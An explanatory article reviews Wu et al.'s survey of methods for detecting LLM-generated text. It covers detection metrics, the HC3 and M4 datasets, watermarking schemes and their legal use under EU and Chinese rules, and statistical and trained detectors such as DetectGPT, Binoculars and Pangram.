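# Wu et al.'s survey of methods for detecting LLM-generated text

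## What did Wu et al. review, and how?

Detecting LLM-generated text means trying to tell whether a person or a large language model (LLM) wrote a passage. An LLM is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that learns from large amounts of text how to continue a passage. Research on detection began before ChatGPT but grew quickly after OpenAI released it in November 2022. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research, covering methods, datasets, attacks and open problems.

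Junchao Wu, Shu Yang, Runzhe Zhan, Yulin Yuan, Lidia Sam Chao and Derek Fai Wong wrote the survey. All six worked at the University of Macau, and Yuan also held a post at Peking University. They posted the first version, *A Survey on LLM-generated Text Detection*, on the preprint server arXiv on 23 October 2023. They submitted it to the journal *Computational Linguistics* in March 2024 and revised it that September. The journal accepted it in November and published it in March 2025, in volume 51(1), pages 275–338.

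Between the first version and the published one, Wu et al. regrouped detection methods from six families into four. They also added discussions of text that people and models write together, the effect of model size, and why detectors often fall short of their published scores in other settings.

### How a model produces text

An LLM writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the step.

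A language model can pick the next token in several ways. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, which is fast but gives monotonous text. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and tends to produce repetitive text. Top-K sampling draws at random from the K most probable tokens. Top-P sampling draws at random from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities together pass a threshold P.

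The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

P(text) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N

This product is tiny for all but very short texts, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum. A token's log-probability is the logarithm of its probability, which is zero if the token was certain and more negative the less likely it was.

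Perplexity turns the average log-probability into a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. Base-2 logarithms give the same result. The logarithms are −1, −2 and −3, which average −2, and raising 2 to the negative of that average gives 4. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, the same as if four tokens had been equally likely at each step.

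Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can run this calculation on a finished text, whoever wrote it. Because models favour probable tokens, their text tends to have lower perplexity than human prose, and many detectors use this difference. However, the result depends on which model's probabilities are used, and the person testing a text seldom has any prompt used to generate it.

### The task, and the reasons for it

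Wu and colleagues treat detection as a yes-or-no question. They write a detector as a function D of a text x:

D(x) = 1 if an LLM generated x, and D(x) = 0 if a human wrote x.

In practice most detectors compute a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as a 1.

The function has no value for a text written partly by a person and partly by a model. A student may write an essay and have a model polish it, or take a model's essay and change some words. Wu and colleagues call the polished essay "AI-revised human-written text", a term they take from Gao and colleagues (2024), and would regulate it lightly. They would still label a machine draft with a few human edits "LLM-generated". This is a reasonable rule for labelling, but it depends on how the text was written, and a detector has only the finished text. Wu and colleagues concede that mixed text may be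 the kind detectors are most often used on.

They sort the methods into four families:

- Watermarking hides a statistical pattern in the text, usually while the model generates it, so that someone can test the text's origin later.
- Statistics-based detectors compute a score such as perplexity and compare it with a threshold, without training on labelled examples. The usual word for working without such training is "zero-shot".
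- Neural-based detectors are classifiers that learn from labelled examples of human and machine text.
- Human-assisted methods rely on the judgement of readers, sometimes with software that highlights telling words.

The 2023 version had separate families for fine-tuned language models, adversarial learning (training a detector against an attacker) and LLMs used as detectors. All three now count as neural-based methods. Some methods don't fit their category neatly. Ghostbuster, which trains a classifier on token probabilities, is listed as statistics-based, and some classifiers without neural networks are listed as neural-based.

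Wu and colleagues give five reasons for detecting LLM-generated text. The first is regulation, by which they mostly mean copyright. Applying a law that protects human creativity requires some way to establish how much of it went into a text. The second is users, who may lose trust in online content if too much of it is machine-written. The third is model development, because LLMs that train on the output of other LLMs may get worse. The fourth is science, where they worry about original research and about whether universities can still check what students know. The fifth is society, where they fear a loss of linguistic diversity and more closed circles of information.

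To show that detection is urgent, Wu et al. cite Hanley and Durumeric (2023), who found that AI-generated articles increased by 55.4% on mainstream news sites and by 457% on misinformation sites between January 2022 and May 2023. These are growth rates, and the survey omits the starting shares of AI-generated articles.

Wu and colleagues also say detection is unnecessary for low-risk uses, especially routine and repeatable tasks, and for text that stays within a small, predictable group of readers.

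Wu et al. do not set a tolerable error rate for any of their five purposes, though that rate differs a lot between them. A university that accuses a student because of a false alarm does real harm, whereas a company filtering its training data loses little if it discards some human writing by mistake.

### Measuring a detector's errors

Suppose a school runs a detector on 1,000 essays, 100 written by models and 900 by students. The detector flags 90 of the models' essays and 45 of the students'.

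| Measure | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of human-written texts wrongly flagged | 45 of 900, or 5% |
| False negative rate | Share of machine-written texts missed | 10 of 100, or 10% |
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | 945 of 1,000, or 94.5% |
| Precision | Share of flags that are right | 90 of 135, or 67% |
| Recall | Share of machine-written texts found | 90 of 100, or 90% |
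| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.77 |

So a detector can be right 94.5% of the time while one flag in three falls on an innocent student.

AUROC, the other common measure, is calculated from the detector's scores, not just its verdicts. It is the probability that the detector scores a random machine text above a random human text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is useful for comparing methods because it covers all possible thresholds, but it doesn't show how many students the school would wrongly accuse at the threshold it picks.

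Wu and colleagues say in their outline that they will cover the false positive rate, but their section on metrics explains only accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and AUROC. An intermediate preprint included a formula for the rate, but its denominator was false positives plus true positives instead of false positives plus true negatives. The published article drops the formula. This gap is odd because the false positive rate is the figure that matters most to a person under suspicion.

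### The literature search

Wu and colleagues followed a protocol for systematic literature reviews that Kitchenham and Charters published in 2007. They asked which methods for detecting LLM-generated text prevail and what the main challenges are. They searched for "authorship attribution" or any of four variants of "text detection", which described the text as deepfake, AI-written, machine-generated or LLM-generated. None of these five phrases contains the word "watermark", although watermarking is one of the four families of methods.

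Wu et al. ran the search string on eight databases and search engines, looking mainly for work that was public before November 2023. Google Scholar returned 210 results, Scopus 133, Web of Science 92 and IEEE Xplore 49. They report no usable count for the other four (arXiv, Springer Link, the ACL Anthology and the ACM Digital Library), because the search functions could not handle the full string or returned barely relevant papers. The missing count for arXiv is unfortunate, because they say a substantial portion of the literature came from there.

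A paper qualified if it met any one of four criteria:

- it reviewed detection methods and their challenges;
- it proposed a detection method;
- it set out challenges and directions for future research;
- it explained why detection is necessary and where it applies.

After removing duplicates and screening by hand, Wu et al. kept 83 papers, most of them from 2023. Their selection criteria were broad. None concerned the quality of the evidence, such as the size of a test set or whether anyone had repeated the result, and an essay with no experiments could qualify under the last criterion.

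For the October 2023 version of the survey, Wu and colleagues searched for papers up to September 2023 and kept 82. The later version added "authorship attribution" to the search string and extended the cut-off by two months. These changes should have produced more hits, but the four counts are identical in both versions, probably because nobody updated the table.

The published article also covers papers from 2024, including those that introduced the detectors Binoculars and TOCSIN, but the authors describe no second search. The survey therefore follows a documented, if loose, procedure only up to the autumn of 2023. The authors selected the 2024 papers themselves, and readers cannot tell which ones they left out.

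### Two datasets: HC3 and M4

Detectors have to be tested on examples of human and machine text, and some are also trained on them. Wu and colleagues describe about twenty collections of such examples, two of which illustrate well what this kind of data can support.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, introduced the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus (HC3). They took questions with existing human answers from public question-and-answer datasets and encyclopedia entries, and entered each one in a new conversation on ChatGPT's preview website. The English part has 24,322 questions, 58,546 human answers and 26,903 ChatGPT answers. The Chinese part has 12,853 questions, 22,259 human answers and 17,522 ChatGPT answers.

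HC3 was early and many later studies used it. Its machine side, however, comes from a single model, with one answer to most questions, and Wu and colleagues fault the lack of variety in the prompts. The human side is narrow too. Of the human answers in English, 51,336, or 88%, come from one Reddit forum, "Explain Like I'm Five". A classifier that trains on this material may learn to separate chatty forum posts from tidy ChatGPT answers, which is an easier job than separating people from machines in general. Length alone gives away something: the ChatGPT answers are on average 39% longer in English and 13% longer in Chinese. (Wu and colleagues write that LLM text tends to be about twice as long as human text. HC3, one of the studies they cite in that passage, does not bear this out.)

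*M4*, by Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023), is broader. It contains 147,895 texts, 35,798 by people and 112,097 by six models: GPT-4, ChatGPT, an older GPT-3.5 model, Cohere, Dolly-v2 and BLOOMz. The texts include encyclopedia articles, how-to guides, Reddit answers, news, abstracts of scientific papers and peer reviews, and the team wrote two to eight prompts for each model. *M4* covers seven languages: Arabic, Bulgarian, Chinese, English, Indonesian, Russian and Urdu. In their prose, Wu and colleagues write that it covers "more than ten languages" and includes text from LLaMa and FlanT5, but their table correctly lists the seven languages and six models.

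M4's coverage is uneven. About 70% of the texts are in English, and the machine text in other languages comes from only one or two models, always ChatGPT and in three languages also GPT-3.5. Every English text has at least 1,000 characters, so M4 provides little evidence about short messages. Wu and colleagues would also like more text altered to escape detection.

Wang and colleagues' main finding was that detectors did much worse on subjects or source models absent from the training data, usually by classifying machine text as human. One of their classifiers was almost perfect on Reddit answers and scientific abstracts after training on texts of the same kind. This finding is relevant to every score in the survey.

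### Why the survey's percentages do not form a ranking

Wu and colleagues relay the results that each paper reported and did not run a common test of their own. The survey lists an F1 score of 99.0 for Ghostbuster, an accuracy of 98.54% for LLMDet and an AUROC of 91.8% for AuthentiGPT. Because the papers used different texts, source models and measures, these scores don't show which detector would do best on the same essays.

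Relative gains are even harder to interpret. The survey reports that one classifier beat GPTZero, a commercial detector, by 183.8% in F1 score. Since an F1 score cannot exceed 1, GPTZero scored at most 0.35 in that comparison. The new classifier may be very good, or the test may have suited GPTZero very badly, but we can't tell which from the percentage.

Wu et al. acknowledge that detectors with impressive results often underperform on test sets that other researchers built. They list causes such as the settings used to generate the text and how it was cut to length. They add that many test sets "often favor the detectors built by their creators". This weakens even comparisons within a single paper, where detectors are tested on the same texts, because the team reporting that its detector won has usually also chosen those texts.

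## How does watermarking work, and can the law rely on it?

Unlike the other three families of detection methods, watermarking requires somebody to mark the text before anyone can detect it. The advantage is that the detector looks for one known pattern, so its operator can calculate how often human writing would show that pattern by chance.

Most watermark designs rely on the fact that a model can often choose between several suitable words. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example "The weather today was cold and", which could be followed by either "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice. A watermark biases the choice or makes it by a secret rule, which leaves a statistical trace over a few hundred words.

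### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a design on which many later ones build. The software takes four steps for each new token:

1. It runs the previous token through a hash function, which always turns the same token into the same random-looking number.
2. It feeds that number to a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green share, γ, is often one half.
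3. It adds a small constant, δ, to the score of every green token before applying the softmax function.
4. It draws the next token from the resulting probabilities.

With δ = 2, a green token's odds against any red token rise by a factor of about 7.4. Where many tokens are equally likely, the model picks a green one about 88% of the time instead of 50%. The boost has little effect where one token is nearly certain. If "Obama" has a probability of 99% after "Barack", its probability stays at or above 93% even when it is red and every alternative is green. This protects the meaning of the text but leaves very little of the watermark in predictable passages.

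To test a text, the detector rebuilds each green list from the preceding token and counts the green tokens, G. Someone who knows nothing of the lists should hit green with a share γ of the T tokens. The detector measures how far the count lies above that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation in the count. For 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, about 100 would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 128 green tokens has a z of about 4.0. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which human text should exceed only about 3 times in 100,000.

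They tested the method on OPT-1.3B, a small open model. With δ = 2, watermarked passages of 200 tokens contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. With δ = 1, it caught only 76.7%, so a weaker watermark is harder to detect. Many of the missed passages were ones where the model had little choice of words. In one, the model reproduced an existing news story almost word for word, and z was −1.1.

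Repetition can cause the opposite error, in which the detector flags human text as watermarked. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name fifty times will have fifty green tokens from that pair alone. The remedy is to count each repeated pair only once.

Wu and colleagues write that this method "does not require access to the LLM's API or parameters". That is true of detection, which needs only the hash function, the random number generator and any secret key. But embedding the watermark means changing the model's scores at every token, so only whoever runs the model can do it. The survey later describes embedding a watermark in GPT-4 as nearly impossible for outsiders.

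### What rewording does to the count

Suppose somebody rewords the 200-token text and 112 green tokens remain. Then z falls to about 1.7, and a detector with its threshold at that level would flag between 4% and 5% of human texts. Some of the signal survives, though, and z grows with the square root of the text's length. If 56% of the tokens are still green, a text of about 1,100 tokens would bring z back to 4.

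Changing one token can turn two tokens red, since the new token may be red and the change also alters the list for the token after it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues work out a worst case for a stricter version of their watermark, which bans red tokens outright. If an attacker who knows the lists changes 200 of 1,000 tokens, 600 are still green and z is still 6.3. They conclude that removing the watermark from a long text means changing roughly a quarter of the tokens or more. This is less reassuring for a short text with the softer watermark, which starts with a smaller surplus of green tokens.

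Seeding the lists with several preceding tokens makes the rule harder for an outsider to work out, but it makes the watermark more fragile. If five tokens set each list, one edit changes the next five lists. Wu and colleagues describe a design called SIR that is meant to avoid this trade-off by deriving the lists from the meaning of the preceding text, which swapping in a synonym should barely change.

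Wu and colleagues also report that attacked watermarks were detectable "after an average of just 800 tokens", and suggest that watermarking may be the most reliable detection method. The number comes from a follow-up study by Kirchenbauer's group and applies to text that people had heavily paraphrased, with the false positive rate set at 1 in 100,000. Wu and colleagues mention neither condition. Detection would take fewer tokens if more false positives were allowed. Still, 800 tokens is about 600 words, which is longer than most emails, reviews and social media posts.

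Machine paraphrasing can remove a watermark. Hamamoto (2026), in *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand*, cites a Berkeley test of several watermarks in which rewriting by GPT-3.5 removed even the best one more than 60% of the time.

### Steering the random draw

The green-list method changes the model's probabilities. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) points out that the watermark is therefore not "undetectable" in the cryptographic sense, so someone without the key could in principle notice it. Other designs leave the probabilities alone and replace only the random draw.

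The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a watermarking scheme in 2022. The software uses a secret key and the preceding few tokens to compute a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. It then picks the token with the highest value of r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. Averaged over all possible keys, a token with a probability of 30% is chosen 30% of the time, just as in ordinary sampling. But the chosen tokens tend to have high values of r, so anyone with the key can recompute those values and check for the watermark. The drawback is that with one fixed key, the same prompt always gets the same answer.

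Kuditipudi and colleagues (2023) use a long secret sequence of random numbers to guide how the model samples each token. Their detector searches for the stretch of the sequence that best fits the text, allowing for inserted or missing tokens. Wu and colleagues report that the watermark survived changes to 40–50% of the tokens, and call the method "the first distortion-free watermarking strategy".

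The real advance in Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme was resistance to editing. Aaronson's earlier scheme already kept the model's probabilities intact on average. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir also published a scheme about two months before Kuditipudi's, with a proof that nobody without the key can feasibly tell marked output from unmarked.

### Marking sentences, or marking finished text

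SemStamp, by Hou and colleagues (2023), marks whole sentences. It converts each candidate sentence into numbers that represent its meaning, and divides the space of possible meanings into marked and unmarked regions. The model generates candidates for each sentence until one lands in a marked region. A paraphrase keeps roughly the same meaning, so it often stays in a marked region.

The weakness is that a text has far fewer sentences than tokens. If the marked regions fill half of the space, a text whose ten sentences all fall in them has a z-score of only 3.2 by the formula above.

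Software can also mark a text after the model has finished it. Easymark swaps ordinary spaces for Unicode characters that look almost identical. Other methods assign each word a 0 or a 1 and replace some of the 0 words with synonyms assigned a 1.

| Design | Cost in text quality | Robustness | Access needed to embed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | Small, and greatest where the model has a moderate choice of words | Survives light editing if the text is long | The model's scores at every token |
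| Steered random draw | None on average, but less variety with a fixed key | Varies; Kuditipudi and colleagues' version tolerates many edits | Control of the draw |
| Sentence-level | Small, but rejected sentences slow the model down | Better against paraphrase, weak in short texts | The ability to request new sentences |
| Added afterwards | None for spaces; synonyms may shift the meaning | Poor once somebody knows what to look for | Only the finished text |

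### Which developers watermark text?

Wu and colleagues finished revising their survey in September 2024, a month before Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature*. The survey therefore does not cover the design that Google and Anthropic now use.

Dathathri and colleagues (2024) developed a watermarking method called tournament sampling. The software draws several candidate tokens, say eight, from the model's own probabilities, and the same token may appear more than once. It uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate a random score. It then compares the candidates in pairs, and the four with the higher scores go into a second round with new scores. After three rounds, one token is left. A detector with the key recomputes the scores of the tokens in a text and checks whether their average is higher than expected by chance. The default is 30 rounds, which would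 require over a billion candidates per token, so in practice the software calculates the outcome's probabilities directly.

Google tested the watermark on about 20 million live answers from its chatbot Gemini. According to Hamamoto, the rate of thumbs-up ratings moved by 0.01% and answers took 0.57% longer. Anthropic adds that the differences in ratings were not statistically significant, and that people who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. These results are good evidence that the watermark doesn't spoil a chatbot's answers, but they are little help in judging how well it survives editing.

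Google put SynthID-Text into Gemini in 2024. Anthropic announced its own version in August 2026 and applies it worldwide. By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. It warns that the watermark may be unreliable for six of the older models if a user changes the settings for the random draw.

OpenAI has moved more cautiously. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, dated 5 October 2026, describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's watermark, textGrain, was to reach eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU over the following weeks. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can turn it on anywhere, but it is off by default.

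In OpenAI's own tests on psychology texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages, at a target false positive rate of 1%. Rijo reports that it did substantially worse on mathematics, and that detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words changed. Press reports that Hamamoto cites put detection at about 92% before editing and 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words.

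Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected more passages of the same length than OpenAI did, with a false positive rate hundreds of times lower. The gap may be partly due to the models, since a chatbot with polished answers probably has fewer words to choose from than a small, older model. OpenAI's figures are more useful to a teacher or a regulator.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, audio, images and video, in a machine-readable format so that others can detect it as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

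The Act requires solutions that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". They need not be watermarks; metadata or logs can also count. But text loses its metadata when a user copies it into another document. The Act also exempts systems that only assist with standard editing, so a grammar checker need not mark the essays it corrects.

Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that describes how to comply with Article 50. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate. Providers that sign can rely on its measures, while others must convince the authorities that their own methods work. By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers. The Commission's list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI, Amazon,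 DeepSeek or Alibaba. Those four must still obey Article 50 if they offer generative systems in the EU. Hamamoto puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The code treats short texts differently. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired its drafting, says that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts and that the drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or about 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). That limit is technically sensible, but many product reviews and social media posts fall below it.

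Article 50(4) also requires organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest to disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

China's labelling rules also cover text. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued them in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September 2025. The rules require chatbots and similar services to add a visible label, such as a note at the beginning or end of a text, and a hidden one in file metadata. They encourage but don't require watermarks in the content itself. The rules forbid malicious removal of labels, but a user can delete a visible note in seconds.

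### Where marking fails as regulation

The law can reasonably rely on watermarks to sort large amounts of unedited text from the main commercial models. For example, a platform could use them to label posts, and a developer could use them to keep its own output out of its training data. They work poorly for catching people who want to hide where a text came from.

Anyone can avoid a watermark by choosing a model without one. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for others to run, so users control the software that picks the tokens and can leave the watermark out. The Apache Software Foundation's guidance for contributors, *EU AI Act and copyright*, says that Article 50 applies to open-source systems too. Regulators can require a developer to supply a watermark, but they can't practically make every user keep it.

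Checking for watermarks is also harder than the law's word "interoperable" suggests. Each company has its own key, so a teacher who gets a negative result from Anthropic's detector still doesn't know whether ChatGPT wrote the text. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets the general public test text. Anthropic admits eligible organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational institutions to a private preview, and OpenAI began by giving access to approved researchers and expert organisations.

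The companies have a reason to restrict access to their detectors. With a public detector, someone could edit a machine-written text and retest it until the watermark no longer registers. They could also use trial and error to make a human text appear to come from a particular model. *Securing Large Language Models* (2024) calls such attacks spoofing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the key secret and monitoring queries to the detector.

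Keeping the watermarking rule secret offers only limited protection, because attackers can infer it from the watermarked text. They can collect a model's output and find which tokens follow others unusually often. Hamamoto cites work by Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), who approximated secret rules this way for less than $50. They could then forge watermarks, or remove them with a success rate above 80%.

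Even a genuine watermark doesn't prove who wrote a text. Anthropic says its detector cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Translations carry the watermark too, because Claude chooses every word. A student who writes an essay in Chinese and asks Claude to translate it into English would hand in fully watermarked text, even though the argument is the student's own.

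## How do software and human readers recognise text without a watermark?

If a text has no watermark, a detector can use only its wording. The simplest statistics-based detectors run the text through a language model and average the log-probabilities of its tokens. A high average suggests that a model wrote the text, because models tend to generate probable tokens. Others use each token's rank instead, with the most probable token ranked 1.

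Average log-probability and average rank work fairly well on easy material. In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested them on text from five open models, using each model to score its own output. Average log-probability reached an AUROC of 0.95 on short stories and 0.83 on news articles. Average rank reached 0.83 on the stories and 0.76 on the news.

Both measures can fail when the prompt is unusual. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is unsurprising given the prompt. Without it, "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are an odd pair, and the passage had a higher perplexity under the scoring model than the average human text, so a detector that relied on perplexity would have attributed it to a person. A good detector therefore needs some estimate of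 what perplexity to expect.

### Comparing a text with its alternatives

DetectGPT gets this estimate by altering the text slightly and scoring it again:

1. The software blanks out random two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone, and a small model called T5 fills the gaps.
2. It repeats this about 100 times.
3. The model suspected of writing the text computes the log-probability of the original and of every altered version.
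4. The software subtracts the average for the altered versions from the original's log-probability, and divides the result by their standard deviation.

Text generated by a model tends to sit near a local peak of that model's probability function, so almost any small change makes the text less probable. Human text usually doesn't, so a small change may raise or lower its probability. DetectGPT, which uses this difference to detect generated text, raised the average AUROC on news articles to 0.97. The gain on stories was small because the simple averages already worked well there.

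The method is slow because the model has to score about 100 versions of each text. It also works best with access to the model that wrote the text, which teachers and editors rarely have.

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, replaced the altered texts with alternative tokens. At each position, the software keeps the preceding text as it is and draws other tokens that the model could have chosen there. *Glimpse* offers an example: after "President", a model gives "Joe" a probability of 0.37, "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11 (*Glimpse* (2024)). One run of the model supplies such a list for every position, and the software can draw thousands of alternatives from the lists at almost no cost. The score is

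(log p(x) − mean) / standard deviation

where log p(x) is the log-probability of the actual text, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the sampled alternatives. If a text has a log-probability of −240 and the alternatives average −300 with a standard deviation of 20, the score is 3. Bao and colleagues found that machine text typically scores around 3 and human text around 0. A set of tests that took DetectGPT about 22 hours took the new method four minutes.

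Wu and colleagues report that Fast-DetectGPT improved accuracy over DetectGPT "by approximately 75%". This misreads the result. On text from five open models, the AUROC rose from 0.9554 to 0.9887. On text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, where other models had to do the scoring, it rose from 0.7225 to 0.9338. Bao and colleagues divided each gain by the largest gain possible:

(0.9887 − 0.9554) / (1 − 0.9554) = 74.7%

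(0.9338 − 0.7225) / (1 − 0.7225) = 76.1%

So the method closed about three quarters of the remaining gap to a perfect score. The AUROC rose by 3.5% in the first case and 29% in the second. The second gain matters more in practice because it concerns models whose probabilities outsiders cannot see.

Fast-DetectGPT still depends on machines choosing more probable tokens than people do. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, prove that a model's text scores at least as high as human text on average when the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, approaches zero. They warn that these scores may not separate machine text from human text at high temperatures.

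### Binoculars

Hans and colleagues solve the capybara problem with two similar language models. Their detector, Binoculars, computes

score = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

The numerator measures how unlikely the actual tokens are under one model. The denominator measures how unlikely one model's predictions are under the other at the same positions, which estimates how unlikely any machine's continuation would be in that context. A strange topic raises both numbers, so the ratio changes little.

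The capybara passage has a log-perplexity of 2.20 and a score of 0.73, which implies a log-cross-perplexity of about 3.0. The detector flags scores below 0.901, so it correctly classified the passage as machine text. A text with the same log-perplexity but a log-cross-perplexity of 2.2 would score 1.0, which is about average for human writing.

In Hans and colleagues' tests on news, stories and student essays, the detector Binoculars identified over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Wu and colleagues list it among the methods that require access to the source model, but in these tests it used two open Falcon models and had no access to ChatGPT's probabilities.

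The errors Binoculars makes follow from what it measures. Famous texts can look machine-written because language models have memorised them. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and three of the eleven famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried fell on the machine side of the threshold. In languages that the Falcon models handle badly, Binoculars often mistook machine text for human writing. Random strings of tokens scored about 1.35, well into the human range, because no competent model would produce them. Hans and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to escape detection.

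### Asking a model to rewrite the text

Some detectors don't need probabilities. *Counter Turing Test (CT^2)* (2024) describes RAIDAR, by Mao and colleagues, which has a language model rewrite a text and counts how many characters change. Models tend to make few changes to machine text and more to human text, probably because machine text already follows the patterns the rewriting model would produce.

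Junchao Wu, the survey's first author, developed a related detector called GECScore. It relies on the observation that language models find more grammatical errors in human text than in machine text. A model corrects the grammar, and the software measures how similar the corrected version is to the original. Wu and colleagues report that Wu's method has an AUROC of about 98.62% and "outstanding generalization capabilities".

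GECScore is weak on text by careful writers, or by anyone who runs a draft through a grammar checker, because such text has few errors to correct. According to research cited elsewhere in the survey, grammatical errors alone are an unreliable clue for human readers. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that querying a large model for every text is slow and expensive.

### Training a classifier

Developers usually build a neural-based detector from RoBERTa, a language model that researchers use to classify text. They fine-tune it, or train it further on a narrower task, by showing it labelled human and machine texts and adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. *RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) describes how OpenAI built an early detector this way, with web pages as the human examples and the output of its GPT-2 models as the machine examples.

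Such detectors are often about 95% accurate on the kind of text they trained on, according to Wu and colleagues. But they tend to overfit, learning the subject matter or the habits of one particular model. OpenAI's detector was nearly perfect on GPT-2's text but had an AUROC of only 0.75 on text from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Just a few hundred new examples can adapt a RoBERTa detector to another model, Wu and colleagues report, but somebody first has to know which model to collect them from.

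Rewording machine text can also defeat a classifier, and RADAR trains a detector to resist this. A fixed language model first writes continuations of human web texts. A second model paraphrases these continuations and receives a reward when the detector classifies the result as human. The detector then trains on the human texts, the original machine texts and the paraphrases. The paraphraser and the detector train in turn until the detector stops improving.

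Hu and colleagues tested RADAR on machine text reworded by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not used in RADAR's training. RADAR's AUROC was 0.857, against 0.651 for the best of the other methods. The AUROC for detection by average log-probability fell from 0.887 on the original texts to 0.422 on the reworded ones. A value below 0.5 means that this method usually rated the reworded machine text as more human than the human text.

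Across eight models and four datasets, RADAR outperformed DetectGPT and OpenAI's detector only on paraphrased text. On unaltered machine text, its average AUROC was 0.856, slightly below DetectGPT's 0.867 and OpenAI's 0.900. Wu and colleagues report RADAR's advantage without limiting it to paraphrased text.

### How Pangram trains its detector

The commercial detector Pangram is also a classifier, but its developers chose its training examples more carefully. For each human text, a language model writes a counterpart on the same topic and of about the same length. Pangram's developers call the instruction for this a mirror prompt. *DAMAGE* (2025) gives the template for a customer review, which tells the model to review the same business with the same star rating and in about as many words. For a student essay, the model first suggests a title for the original and then writes a new essay under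 that title. The classifier therefore can't succeed by learning that machines write longer answers or write more often about certain subjects, as it might if it were trained on HC3.

Pangram next retrains the classifier on its mistakes. The company's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) explains that most examples are trivially easy and that a classifier soon stops learning from them. Generating machine-written counterparts for tens of millions of human texts would also cost far too much. Pangram therefore runs an early version of the classifier over a large pool of human texts and picks out those it wrongly flags as machine-written. It adds these texts and their machine-written counterparts to the training set, then trains the classifier again.

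This step is meant to reduce false positives. Pangram Labs' *Technical Report on High Accuracy AI-generated Text Detection* gives a false positive rate of 0.19% in a test on almost 2,000 documents. That is three false alarms at most, so the estimate is rough. *AI坐上文本裁判席，真的靠谱吗* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报 (*Science and Technology Daily*), reports the company's English figure for its newer Pangram 4 as 0.0041%, or about 1 in 24,000. The company ran both tests itself, though *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) also found error rates near zero in an independent test.

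### Can a chatbot do the job?

Many people paste a text into a chatbot and ask who wrote it, but this was unreliable in 2023. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Bhattacharjee and Liu in which ChatGPT mistook about half of the machine-written texts for human ones, while GPT-4 labelled about 95% of the human texts as machine-written. They concluded that language models were becoming less reliable as detectors.

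Newer models have reversed that trend. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models each write 1,000 texts, most of them 150 to 300 words long. Each model then judged all of these texts and 1,000 written by people. The average F1 score was 22.8% for models from 2023 and early 2024, and 93.1% for models from 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, 99.2%.

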